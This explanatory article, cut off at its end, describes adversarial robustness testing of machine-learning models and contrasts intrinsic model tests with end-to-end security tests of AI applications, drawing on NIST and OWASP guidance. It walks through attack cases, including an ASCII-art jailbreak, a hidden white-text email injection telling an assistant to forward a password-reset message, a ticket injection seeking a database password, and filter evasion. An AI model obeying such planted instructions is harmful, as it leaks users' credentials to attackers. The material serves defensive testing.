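# Testing a machine-learning model's own adversarial robustness, and how this differs from testing the security of an application

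## Models, applications and adversarial inputs

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings, its parameters, come from training on data. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "panda". A language model takes text and returns more text. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. Most of the terms below follow that taxonomy.

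Most people use a model through an application, which combines the model with prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, filters and ordinary software. Testing the model differs from testing the application, and a good result on one may be only weak evidence about the other.

### How an application wraps a model

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant for questions about financial reports, similar to an example from Vassilev and colleagues. When an employee asks about a firm's cash flow, the application starts with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that describes the model as a concise financial assistant. It then searches a database for relevant documents (retrieval-augmented generation) and adds them, the earlier conversation and the new question to the prompt, forming one long text. The model turns that text into an answer, which the application displays. In other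 products, ordinary software uses the output, for instance to fill part of a web page or to build a command that runs without human supervision. An agent is an application that repeats this cycle: it passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser, feeds the tool's result back to the model, and continues until the task ends.

An attacker can target each of these steps, and the builder can add a safeguard at each one. A safeguard here means a protection outside the model, such as an input filter, a permission limit or a confirmation step. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not a safeguard in this sense. It changes the model's parameters, so it stays with the model in every application that uses it, while a filter protects only the application that has it.

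Often one organisation trains a model (the developer) and another puts it to use (the deployer). Many companies build a wide range of products on a small number of large, general-purpose models, called foundation models.

### Adversarial examples, in a picture and in a text

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007 up or down, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). No viewer would notice the change, but the label from GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, went from "panda" to "gibbon". A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the picture with both labels.

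The changes misled the model because of their direction. For every pixel, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the model's error, and moved the pixel that way. They explained the effect using a linear model, which multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs and ε = 0.007, the total grows by 700 times the average weight, although each input moves by only 0.007. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them to behave in nearly linear ways because that makes them easier to train.

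Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had offered a different explanation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), that adversarial examples are improbable "pockets" in the input space, which random sampling rarely hits. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception.

Random noise is far less harmful than a chosen change of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet 51% of them still received the right label. Random testing can therefore miss a failure that an attacker who searches for it is much more likely to find. *On Evaluating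 Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure.

Text cannot be changed by amounts as small as 0.007, because it is made of discrete characters. An attacker of a language model has to replace whole characters, words or sentences while keeping the meaning. In the ASCII-art attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a chatbot correctly blocks a request that contains a forbidden term in plain English. The attacker then resends the request with the term drawn in keyboard characters, and the chatbot supplies the harmful information. Vassilev and colleagues put the difference in meaning between the two prompts at exactly zero. The prompts differ by many characters, however, so a test that allowed only small edits, a natural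 rule for the panda image, would never have tried this attack.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The idea is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to work on spam filters in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek at about the same time, showed that linear classifiers have adversarial examples. A linear filter adds up the scores of the words in a message, so a spammer can bring the total below the threshold by adding enough innocent words.

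In 2013 two groups independently turned the search into an optimisation problem that a computer could solve using gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. Biggio and colleagues applied the method to classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs. Szegedy and colleagues applied it to deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a label of their choice. They got AlexNet, a well-known classifier, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 over 64 examples. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published a method that needs only one gradient calculation per image, which made it practical to produce adversarial examples in bulk.

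Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made to fool one network often fool another, an effect now called transfer. This matters for security because an attacker can develop examples on their own model and use them against someone else's. The effect varied widely. Among six small digit classifiers, examples that always fooled the model they were made for caused error rates from 2% to 87% in the other models.

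Adversarial images are still an open research subject. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces the problem with the familiar panda example.

### The parts of a threat model

Nobody can check a claim that a model is robust without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Carlini and colleagues, who group access and budget as "capabilities", argue that a defence proposed without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

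An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Often only some errors matter. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious programs that pass as benign but may not care about benign programs flagged as malicious. Attackers of language models may want forbidden content, private data, or control over the tools the model operates.

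Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and works from its outputs, which may include a numerical confidence score for each label. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

| Setting | What the attacker has | Typical method |
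| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | Architecture and parameters | Calculate gradients and follow them |
| Black-box with scores | Answers to queries, with confidence scores | Estimate the gradients from changes in the scores |
| Black-box without scores | Answers to queries, final labels only | Search along the boundary where the label flips |
| Transfer | A substitute model | Attack the substitute, then try the result on the target |

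Withholding scores slows an attacker but does not stop one. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume a white-box attacker in any case, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

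An attacker's access may be limited to sending queries, or it may include editing a web page that the model will later read or changing the model's parameters. The budget limits how many queries the attacker may send, how much computing time they may use, and how far they may alter an input. For images, the usual limit on alteration is a maximum change per pixel, the ε of the panda example.

Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this type match real threats poorly, but defend them because the limits are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Real attackers often ignore the subtle methods. In a study of a commercial phishing detector, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web-page samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers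 had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the examples came from an optimisation method.

An attack outside the limits stated in a robustness claim does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim has little practical use. For example, a developer may claim robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, and an attacker may succeed under some other measure of distance.

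The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks, which target a trained model at run time. Data poisoning and model theft are separate subjects. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training samples, so the flaw is already in the model when anyone first tests it. Model theft means sending queries to reconstruct the model's parameters or architecture. It can still help with evasion, because an attacker who has a good copy can attack it with white-box methods.

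### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

With language models, two attacks can use similar-looking text but differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input, such as a role-play scene or the ASCII drawing described above, to get the model to produce what its developer forbids.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in data that the model will read while working for a user, who is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a model built into an email program. An attacker who has never opened the program can send a message that tells the model to forward certain emails to the attacker, or to send copies of the message to everyone in the contact list. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data together, as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old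 attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

They also call it "direct" prompt injection when a user overrides the application's system prompt, and they call the third-party attack "indirect". Below, "prompt injection" always means the third-party attack. An injected instruction can use the same phrasing as a jailbreak, so the wording alone does not show which attack it is.

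### Two kinds of test

An intrinsic test gives inputs directly to the model, with no safeguards in between, and scores its outputs. An end-to-end test attacks the finished application through its real entry points, with its safeguards on, and scores the resulting harm.

A developer with many unknown deployers has to start with intrinsic tests. It cannot attack applications it has never seen, some of which will not exist until months after the model's release. The deployers will write their own system prompts, connect their own databases and in some cases train the model further. All these products share the model, so a weakness in it can affect a wide range of them, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. Each application can also create new risks, they add, for instance by exposing data that only it holds, and testing the model alone will not find these risks.

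The need is greater still when a developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model with no application around it. The intrinsic test then comes close to the attacker's real situation. Attackers can also practise on published models. Vassilev and colleagues note that some attack strings researchers computed on open models also work on closed models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface.

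## What an intrinsic test covers and what an end-to-end test covers

An intrinsic test and an end-to-end test can begin with the same attack and end with opposite verdicts, because they differ on five questions.

| Question | Intrinsic test | End-to-end test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the attack enter? | The tester puts it straight into the model's input | The tester sends it through an entry point that real attackers have, such as an inbox or an upload form |
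| What is switched on? | The model alone | The whole application, with its safeguards and production settings |
| What counts as success? | A wrong or forbidden output | Harm that the owner cannot accept, such as a leaked document |
| What may the attacker do? | Whatever the threat model grants, often including full knowledge of the parameters and unlimited queries | What a real attacker of this product could do, within its rate limits and account rules |
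| What does a failure tell the owner to fix? | The model, by training it further or replacing it | Any part that let the attack through, which may not be the model |

Intrinsic and end-to-end tests have separate guidance. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Robustness Testing* describes an intrinsic test. The tester generates adversarial examples, with or without access to the model's parameters, and reports figures such as robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack). Draft guidelines on agentic security products from AMTSO (2026), a standards body for testers of security software, have nearly the opposite scope. The first version covers only scenarios in which the tester can observe and validate an agent's chain of actions, and excludes "jailbreak resistance as a standalone model property".

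### One hostile email, tested twice

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that reads incoming messages, drafts replies and can send them. The company has surrounded the model with a system prompt, a converter that turns each message into plain text, and a filter that deletes anything resembling an injected instruction. The send function requires the user to confirm any message to an outside address.

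An outsider emails an employee about an unpaid invoice. Below the signature, the email contains an instruction for the assistant to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to the outsider. This prompt injection is in white text on a white background, so the employee never sees it.

For the intrinsic test, the tester puts the text of the email, including the hidden sentence, into the model's input, below a request to summarise the message and draft a reply. The tester also describes a function for sending email, so that the model has a format for requesting it. The attack succeeds if the output contains a command to forward the reset message. No email is sent, because no software carries out the command. The tester can repeat this with hundreds of wordings and, with access to the model's parameters, can use gradients to find new ones.

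Even this test needs a small piece of an application. The tester has to make up a task for the injection to disrupt, and a different task might give a different result. A jailbreak test needs no such task, since the tester can just send the forbidden request.

For the end-to-end test, the tester sends the email from an outside account to a test employee's inbox. The employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, and the tester watches the outside mailbox. Before the reset message can arrive there, five things have to happen:

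1. The company's mail server accepts the hostile email.
2. The converter keeps the white text.
3. The filter misses it.
4. The model issues the forwarding command.
5. The employee clicks "confirm".

A tester who watches only the outside mailbox will not know which of these points stopped an attack, so they also need the application's logs.

The tester might try 200 wordings and find that 60 of them make the bare model produce the forwarding command. None would cause a leak in the product, because the filter would delete the hidden sentence every time.

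### Findings that only one test can produce

The 60 successes reveal a weakness in the model that the filter hides. The end-to-end result of 0 in 200 is accurate for these wordings and this product, but it depends entirely on the filter. If an attacker finds a wording that the filter misses, the employee's confirmation may be the only safeguard left. Another team's product built on the same model without a filter would have the same weakness. An intrinsic test can also find failures that this product never triggers, for instance in a language that none of its staff use.

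A missing permission check is the reverse case. Suppose the function that reads mail connects through an administrator's account, which can open every mailbox in the company. An employee asks what the finance director wrote to the bank last week, and the assistant answers. The harm requires no adversarial example, and the model has done its job correctly by summarising the messages it received. The answer is forbidden only because of who asked, and the bare model has no mailbox accounts or access rights for a tester to check. OWASP's *LLM08*, an entry in a list of security risks from a nonprofit foundation for software security, describes a similar case in which a plugin meant to read one user's documents connects through an account with access to everybody's files.

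An end-to-end test of the assistant could produce several other findings that an intrinsic test cannot:

- The converter passes white text to the model, although no reader can see it.
- The window that displays drafts loads images from any web address, so a draft with a specially built image link sends data out as soon as the employee opens it.
- A message that someone deleted last month is still in the assistant's search index.
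- Employees confirm outgoing messages without reading them, because the assistant asks forty times a day.

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, part of an open guide to AI security, recommends checks similar to three of these: how the application displays output, whether deletions reach the index, and whether "approval fatigue" makes human oversight ineffective.

### Between the bare model and the product

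Many tests fall somewhere between these two, and their results are easy to misread unless the tester states what was switched on.

The smallest addition to a test of the bare model is the application's system prompt. Prompt Fuzzer, an open-source tool that the OWASP AI Exchange reviews, attacks only an application's system prompt. For the email assistant, the tester would add the company's real prompt, perhaps with a line that forbids the model to follow instructions found in emails, and run the 200 wordings again. If the successes drop from 60 to 20, the line helps. However, the OWASP AI Exchange warns that a control that exists only in a system prompt is not enforced against injection.

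A test with the filter on measures the filter and the model together. To get past the filter, the tester replaces words with synonyms, changes the encoding or alters the formatting. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that this is in essence an evasion attack on the filter. If the filter is itself a trained classifier, testers can run a separate intrinsic test on it. The Alan Turing Institute describes a close parallel in which testers attack a spam filter with character substitutions, synonyms and formatting tricks that leave a phishing email readable to people.

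Neither arrangement includes the tools. They can also be missing from tests that use PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for attacking generative AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* describes it as a framework for testing behaviour that passes through a model, not for running real autonomous agents. A tester who wants to know whether an email is actually sent needs more than PyRIT.

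Testers usually use a full copy of the application in a test environment, with dummy employees and dummy mail. This comes closest to production without risking anyone's data, but small differences from production can make the results misleading. If the copy's send function only writes to a log, the test will not show whether the real mail server would have rejected the message. If the test employee has administrator rights, the test may report leaks that no ordinary employee could cause.

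A faulty test can also look like good security. If the company's spam filter discards the hostile email, nothing leaks, and a careless tester will credit the model with stopping the attack. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends first checking that every control works under normal conditions. For applications that search documents, it advises adding a test document through the real pipeline and confirming that the search returns it before judging whether the model acts on it.

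### The OWASP AI Exchange procedure for evasion

The OWASP AI Exchange has separate test procedures for prompt injection and for evasion, which uses adversarial examples against a model's ordinary task, such as classification. The evasion procedure combines intrinsic and end-to-end tests. Testers do most of the search for adversarial examples on the model, but the application determines which inputs are possible and which errors matter.

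It begins with feasibility. The tester asks whether an altered input could get past the checks on its way in, such as anomaly detection or a human overseer. The answer limits how much the input can be altered. This limit may be a mathematical distance, a score for visual similarity or a rule specific to the field, such as a number of decibels for audio. The tester also asks whether an attacker could make the input at all. If a system takes its pictures directly from a low-resolution camera, an attacker has little ability to make small, precise changes. The panda attack would probably not be feasible there, because it set every pixel individually. The email filter is much more exposed, because the sender chooses every character of the message and the hidden part does not have to look normal to a reader.

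Four searches follow, in this order:

1. A perfect-knowledge (white-box) attack uses the model's parameters, for example with Projected Gradient Descent, which follows the gradients in repeated small steps. The tester tries changes spread over the whole input and, where feasible, changes confined to one area. The starting inputs should include some that belong to no class the model knows.
2. A zero-knowledge (black-box) attack uses only the model's outputs. Square Attack is the example given.
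3. A transfer attack starts from a substitute model.
4. A heuristic attack relies on knowledge of the subject. The tester might check whether the model labels a red balloon on a sidewalk as a stop sign.

The tester can stop once a search finds a feasible input with unacceptable consequences. Otherwise, the tester keeps searching until they have put in as much effort as the relevant attacker could and would.

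The tester may skip the perfect-knowledge attack if attackers could not obtain the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming a white-box attacker even then, but for the OWASP AI Exchange, the question is only whether one system withstands its likely attackers. A pass that relies on secret parameters no longer holds if they leak.

In its worked example, a system that estimates a horse's age from a photograph fails the test, but would have passed if the tester had stopped after the zero-knowledge search. The tester thinks it very unlikely that anyone could steal the model, so they skip the perfect-knowledge attack. The zero-knowledge search finds some adversarial images, but most are not feasible and the rest cause harmless errors. No existing model does a similar job, but there is a database of horse pictures with ages, and the likely attackers include a machine-learning expert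 with several days to spare. The tester therefore trains a substitute model on the database and attacks it with Projected Gradient Descent. Some of the resulting images also fool the real model, and one of these would cause unacceptable harm.

If the transfer attack had found nothing, that would have been weaker evidence, because an attack built with a different substitute model might still have worked. The Alan Turing Institute lists poor transfer between models among the limitations of robustness testing.

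The procedure also tests whether the system can slow down or stop an attacker's search. OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use* recommends rate limits for this purpose, preferably per user. If a product allowed 50 queries a day, an attack that needs 1,000 would take 20 days from one account. Such a limit would have done little in the horse example, where the attacker searches on their own substitute model.

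A tester who is unsure whether an input is feasible can run a separate experiment, such as building the altered object and putting it in front of the camera. If the tester finds feasible inputs with unacceptable consequences, the system fails, and the owner has to add protections and repeat the test until the system passes. Depending on the use, serious harm may require only one such input or a whole series. A system that passes may still be vulnerable to new attacks, because the available tools mostly implement published ones.

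### The OWASP AI Exchange procedure for prompt injection

The OWASP AI Exchange also calls jailbreaks "prompt injection", so this procedure covers both attacks. The procedure is much closer to a pure end-to-end test.

The tester collects known attacks, sets aside those whose success the owner would accept, and adapts the rest to the product. In a car dealership's chatbot, the unacceptable output might be a quoted price. In the email assistant, the obvious target is the send function, and a general collection of jailbreaks is unlikely to include a request for a colleague's password-reset message.

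Where possible, each attack gets its own detection rule so that the test can run automatically. In one example, the attack asks for John's phone number, and the rule counts any series of digits in the answer as a hit. A date or a made-up number would also match, so a person has to check the hits. Another example, similar to the hostile email, is a support ticket with white-on-white text telling the system to retrieve the main database password and put it in the reply. The rule for this attack checks for a call to the password tool followed by any tool action that sends data outside. When the harm happens after the model's answer, the OWASP AI Exchange considers this kind of check typically more effective than scanning the answer.

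The tester then sends the attacks to the system's programming interface (API) instead of directly to the model, so that the same filters and detectors apply as in production. An attack that would arrive inside untrusted data has to follow the same route as that data, which may require a special test interface. The model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration must match production. Because a model's outputs vary, the tester runs each attack several times.

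The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing agents separately with single messages and with long exchanges. A restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. Someone attacking the email assistant could spread a request over a week of harmless-looking emails, and a test that used only single emails would miss the attack.

An attack that works technically counts as a test failure only if the system's owner cannot accept its severity, given its likelihood. The tester first judges how bad the result is in context. For example, dangerous information matters less if users could easily find it elsewhere, and a price quoted by a chatbot matters more if it is legally binding. The tester then considers how likely the attack is, assuming attackers already know all the attacks in the set. The likelihood is high if attackers can type into the system themselves. If they have to plant text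 in its data, the likelihood depends on whether they can do that unnoticed. An attack that triggers an alert may still count as a pass if the response is fast enough to limit the damage.

By this rule, a leaked password-reset message is a clear failure for the email assistant, because anyone can send an email and the outsider could use the reset link before a security team reads the alert. An injected instruction that only adds a joke to a draft might count as a pass, since the employee sees the draft before it goes out.

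The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare outcomes with a high impact, so a system can fail the test even if an attack works only once in 200 attempts. It also gives little weight to how many variations an attacker had to try, because tools that generate variations are widely available and resisting them mainly stops casual attackers. An intrinsic test treats that number as a main result. Under the OWASP AI Exchange's approach, the verdict depends on what the system's owner will accept, so two companies could run identical attacks, get identical results and reach different conclusions. For agents, it also asks testers to report how often each finding recurs, which gives readers something to compare.

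Both procedures also need tests with harmless inputs, because a filter that deleted every incoming email would stop every attack in the set but make the assistant useless.

### Testing tool permissions without the model

The email assistant should never open one employee's mailbox for another. A tester could check this in conversation by trying to get the model to request the wrong mailbox. If nothing leaks, however, either the read function refused the request or the model never made it. In the second case, the permission check could be missing altogether, and the next version of the model or a better-worded attack would expose the gap.

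The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing access control without the model. The tester writes the tool call by hand and sends it directly to the part of the system that controls access. For the assistant, the tester logs in as one employee and calls the read function on another employee's mailbox. Ordinary permission code normally gives the same answer every time, so one call can show whether it allows that access, while a hundred conversations with the model might not. The tester still has to repeat the check for each function and each type of user.

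Document search needs the same kind of test. The tester queries the index with different users' credentials and compares the results with what each user may read. If the search returns a passage the user may not read, the test fails even when the model doesn't use it, because the access control has already let the data through.

These tests assume that the check exists outside the model, as security guidance recommends. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends checking authorization for every request in the systems that carry out the actions, "rather than relying on an LLM to decide". In Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google similarly advises app developers to have the services behind the model verify each request. OWASP also recommends putting user approval inside the extension that performs the action. In the email assistant, the confirmation step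 would belong in the send function, where the model's output cannot bypass it. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first and excessive agency third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications.

Perfect permission checks would not stop the hostile email, though. The employee is allowed to read their own password-reset message and to send mail, and the attack needs no other rights, so the checks correctly allow it. The tester has to put the model back and run the whole chain to find this failure.

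### What conventional penetration testing adds

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses before criminals do. For web applications, testers have long had manuals such as OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* (WSTG). Much of an AI application is ordinary software with ordinary flaws. The email assistant opens PDF attachments, stores passwords for the mail server and displays web content. A malicious PDF could exploit a flaw in the program that extracts its text without involving the model.

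The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a server that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. An attacker may be able to use familiar web attacks to make the server send requests to internal addresses, pass it database commands, or get it to place a script in another user's browser. The OWASP AI Exchange also attributes many failures in applications that search documents to the pipeline or its configuration, for example when the index did not copy access rights from the original files. Testers who only send prompts will not find these failures.

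Some failures require both a flaw in the model and a flaw in the application. Suppose a hostile email gets the model to include a web script in a draft, and the window that displays drafts runs it. A tester who sees only the model's output would find odd text that looks harmless, while a conventional tester who tries scripts in every form field may never consider the model as a source of them. The OWASP AI Exchange argues that combining the two kinds of testing is more effective than either alone, and that teams need people with both skills.

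For agents, it divides a penetration test into four layers: the language model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure, and communication between agents. The infrastructure tests include checking whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter its own logs, which the company would need after an incident. Testers rank the findings by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it (a sent email, for example, can't be reliably recalled).

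### The four layers of the OWASP AI Testing Guide

The AI Testing Guide, a separate OWASP project, contains 32 tests in four layers. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, and OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project. The layer descriptions below follow the summary in Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, and the last column applies them to the email assistant.

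| Layer | Number of tests | What they examine | Examples | For the email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | 14 | Prompts, interfaces and integrated logic | Indirect prompt injection, prompt disclosure, limits on agent behaviour | Send the hostile email to the inbox |
| Model | 7 | Robustness, alignment and resistance to attack | Evasion, membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data), goal alignment | Attack the injection filter as a classifier |
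| Infrastructure | 6 | Pipeline, orchestration and runtime environment | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, plugin boundary violations | Call the read function for someone else's mailbox |
| Data | 5 | Integrity, privacy and origin of data | Training-data exposure, runtime exfiltration, data minimisation | Check whether the model repeats private mail from its training data |

Each test follows the same four steps: define an objective, execute the test, interpret the response and recommend a remedy.

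The model layer corresponds only loosely to intrinsic tests, and the application layer only loosely to end-to-end tests. The application layer includes tests for hallucinations, toxic output and biased content, all of which a tester could run on a bare model. The model layer includes a test for poisoned training sets, which concerns how the model was trained more than how it behaves under attack. None of the 32 tests has "jailbreak" in its name, so one tester might file a jailbreak under prompt injection in the application layer, while another might file the same jailbreak under goal alignment in the model layer. Readers of a report that lists only the layers it covered can't tell whether the filters were on, or whether the tester scored the model's text or the resulting harm.

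The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers of agents to set their minimum coverage before they start, including the layers, the depth and the number of attacks, and to report every untested threat category as a finding. For the email assistant, such a report might say that the tester sent 200 single emails through the production filter, tried no attacks spread over several messages, and never opened an attachment.

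## Defining a model's robustness

An intrinsic test produces a number, and two testers can compare their numbers only if both measured the same thing. Researchers have precise definitions of robustness for classifiers. All of them depend on the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows.

### From one input to a whole dataset

Let *f* be a classifier, *x* an input with the true label *y*, and *S*(*x*) the perturbation set of *x*, which usually contains every input within some distance ε of *x*. The model is robust at *x* if *f*(*x′*) = *y* for every *x′* in *S*(*x*). Researchers differ on how to treat inputs that the model already misclassifies. Carlini and colleagues note that some count any perturbed input that changes the model's prediction as an adversarial example, even if the original prediction was wrong.

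Robust accuracy is the share of a dataset's inputs at which the model is robust. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly, but for 60 of those 90, some allowed alteration makes it choose a wrong label. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 30%. A tester who leaves out the ten initial errors would report 33%. Carlini and colleagues also give a more general version, the worst-case loss, which takes the largest error that any allowed alteration can cause on each input and averages these errors over the dataset. If a wrong label counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the worst-case loss here is 0.7, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy.

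A tester can also measure robustness without fixing ε, by estimating how far each input is from the nearest one that the model gets wrong. This distance is the minimal perturbation, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls the "minimum adversarial distortion". Any successful attack gives an upper limit on it, and a certificate (a proof that no alteration up to a certain size causes an error) gives a lower limit.

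Many papers report the average or median minimal perturbation, which can hide large differences between models. For example, one model might have a minimal perturbation of 0.5 on every input, while another has almost 0 on half of its inputs and 1 on the rest. Both average about 0.5. At ε = 0.4 the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%, but at ε = 0.6 the first drops to 0% and the second stays at 50%. A curve of robust accuracy against ε would show this difference. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) ranks attack methods using whole curves for the same reason. Averages can also hide weak classes. *GF-Score* (2026) splits a robustness score by class and finds that models with higher overall scores tend to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes.

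### L0, L2 and L-infinity

All of this assumes a way to measure distance. For images, researchers mostly use norms, which turn a list of changes into one number:

- L0 is the number of values that changed, however large each change is.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, however many values changed.

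The panda attack changed every pixel value by 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph of the usual size for such classifiers has 150,528 values, so the change has an L2 length of about 2.7. Turning two pixels from black to white changes six values by 1, since each pixel has three colour values, and has nearly the same L2 length, 2.4. In L-infinity, however, the two-pixel change is over 140 times larger (1 against 0.007), and in L0 it is about 25,000 times smaller (6 values against 150,528).

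### A linear classifier worked by hand

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with weights *w* = (3, −4) and constant *b* = 1. It calculates the score 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ + 1 and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. At *x* = (2, 1) the score is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so an attacker has to lower it by at least 3 to change the answer.

In L2, the shortest path to the boundary runs in the direction opposite to *w*. Each unit of distance along it lowers the score by the length of *w*, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The boundary is therefore 3/5 = 0.6 away, at the point (1.64, 1.48).

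In L-infinity, the attacker may change both inputs by the full amount, so they lower *x*₁ and raise *x*₂ together. Each unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the boundary is 3/7, or about 0.43, away, near (1.57, 1.43). In L0, changing one input is enough, for instance lowering *x*₁ from 2 to 1. The score is zero at each of these boundary points, and any further step in the same direction changes the answer.

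Now compare a second classifier, which ignores *x*₂ and uses the score *x*₁ − 1.5. At the same point its score is 0.5.

| Norm | Distance to the boundary, first classifier | Distance to the boundary, second classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| L0 | 1 input | 1 input |

The first classifier is more robust in L2, the second is more robust in L-infinity, and they are equally robust in L0. We can't say how robust either classifier is, or which is more robust, without specifying the norm.

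Distances also depend on units, so specifying the norm isn't quite enough. If *x*₁ is a length in centimetres and the developer switches to millimetres, its value becomes 20 and its weight becomes 0.3. The first classifier makes the same decisions as before, but its L2 distance rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

### Random failures, noise and unfamiliar data

Suppose the threat model allows changes of up to 0.5 in each input. The first classifier is not robust at (2, 1), since changing each input by 0.43 can be enough to change its answer. Yet only about 1% of changes picked at random from the allowed square do so, because all the failures lie in one small corner.

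That 1% is the probability of failure under random perturbation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes this probability as a measure of robustness. The tester chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function *s* that is zero or higher whenever the model fails. For a classifier, *s* can be the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the right one. The measure is the probability that *s*(*X*) ≥ 0 when *X* is drawn from that distribution. A probability of exactly zero corresponds to robustness in the usual sense. When the probability is above zero, it also measures how common failures are, which a minimal perturbation does not.

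Failures may be too rare to find by plain sampling, so Webb and colleagues search for them in stages. They draw random alterations, keep the fraction closest to failure, generate new alterations around those, and repeat until some make the model fail. Multiplying the fractions from each stage gives an estimate of the probability of failure. If each stage keeps a tenth, nine stages reach one in a billion. When the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the method stops and returns zero, but a failure may still exist because the result is a statistical estimate.

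Whether this measure suits a test depends on what causes the inputs to change. Webb and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose classifier will never be perfect and whose maker needs to know if the risk is acceptable. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a similar probability explicitly for settings without an attacker, and counts only pairs of nearby inputs that are likely to occur in the real world. An attacker who can calculate gradients will use them to search directly for inputs that fail, so it may make little difference to them whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.0001%.

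Accuracy on noisy data is the same kind of average. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate it. Sampling this way does not give the worst case.

Handling unfamiliar data is a separate problem from resisting adversarial changes. A classifier trained on one hospital's scans may do badly on scans from another hospital's machine, even though nobody has altered them. The test for this is ordinary accuracy on the new dataset, which involves no original input or perturbation set. High robust accuracy at a small ε is little evidence that the model will do well on the new scans, because they are not within ε of the old ones.

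### Scores that claim to do without attacks

For a large network, the exact minimal perturbation is usually impractical to compute, and an attack may fail only because it is weak. Some researchers have therefore sought scores that depend only on the model. Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates a lower bound on the minimal perturbation.

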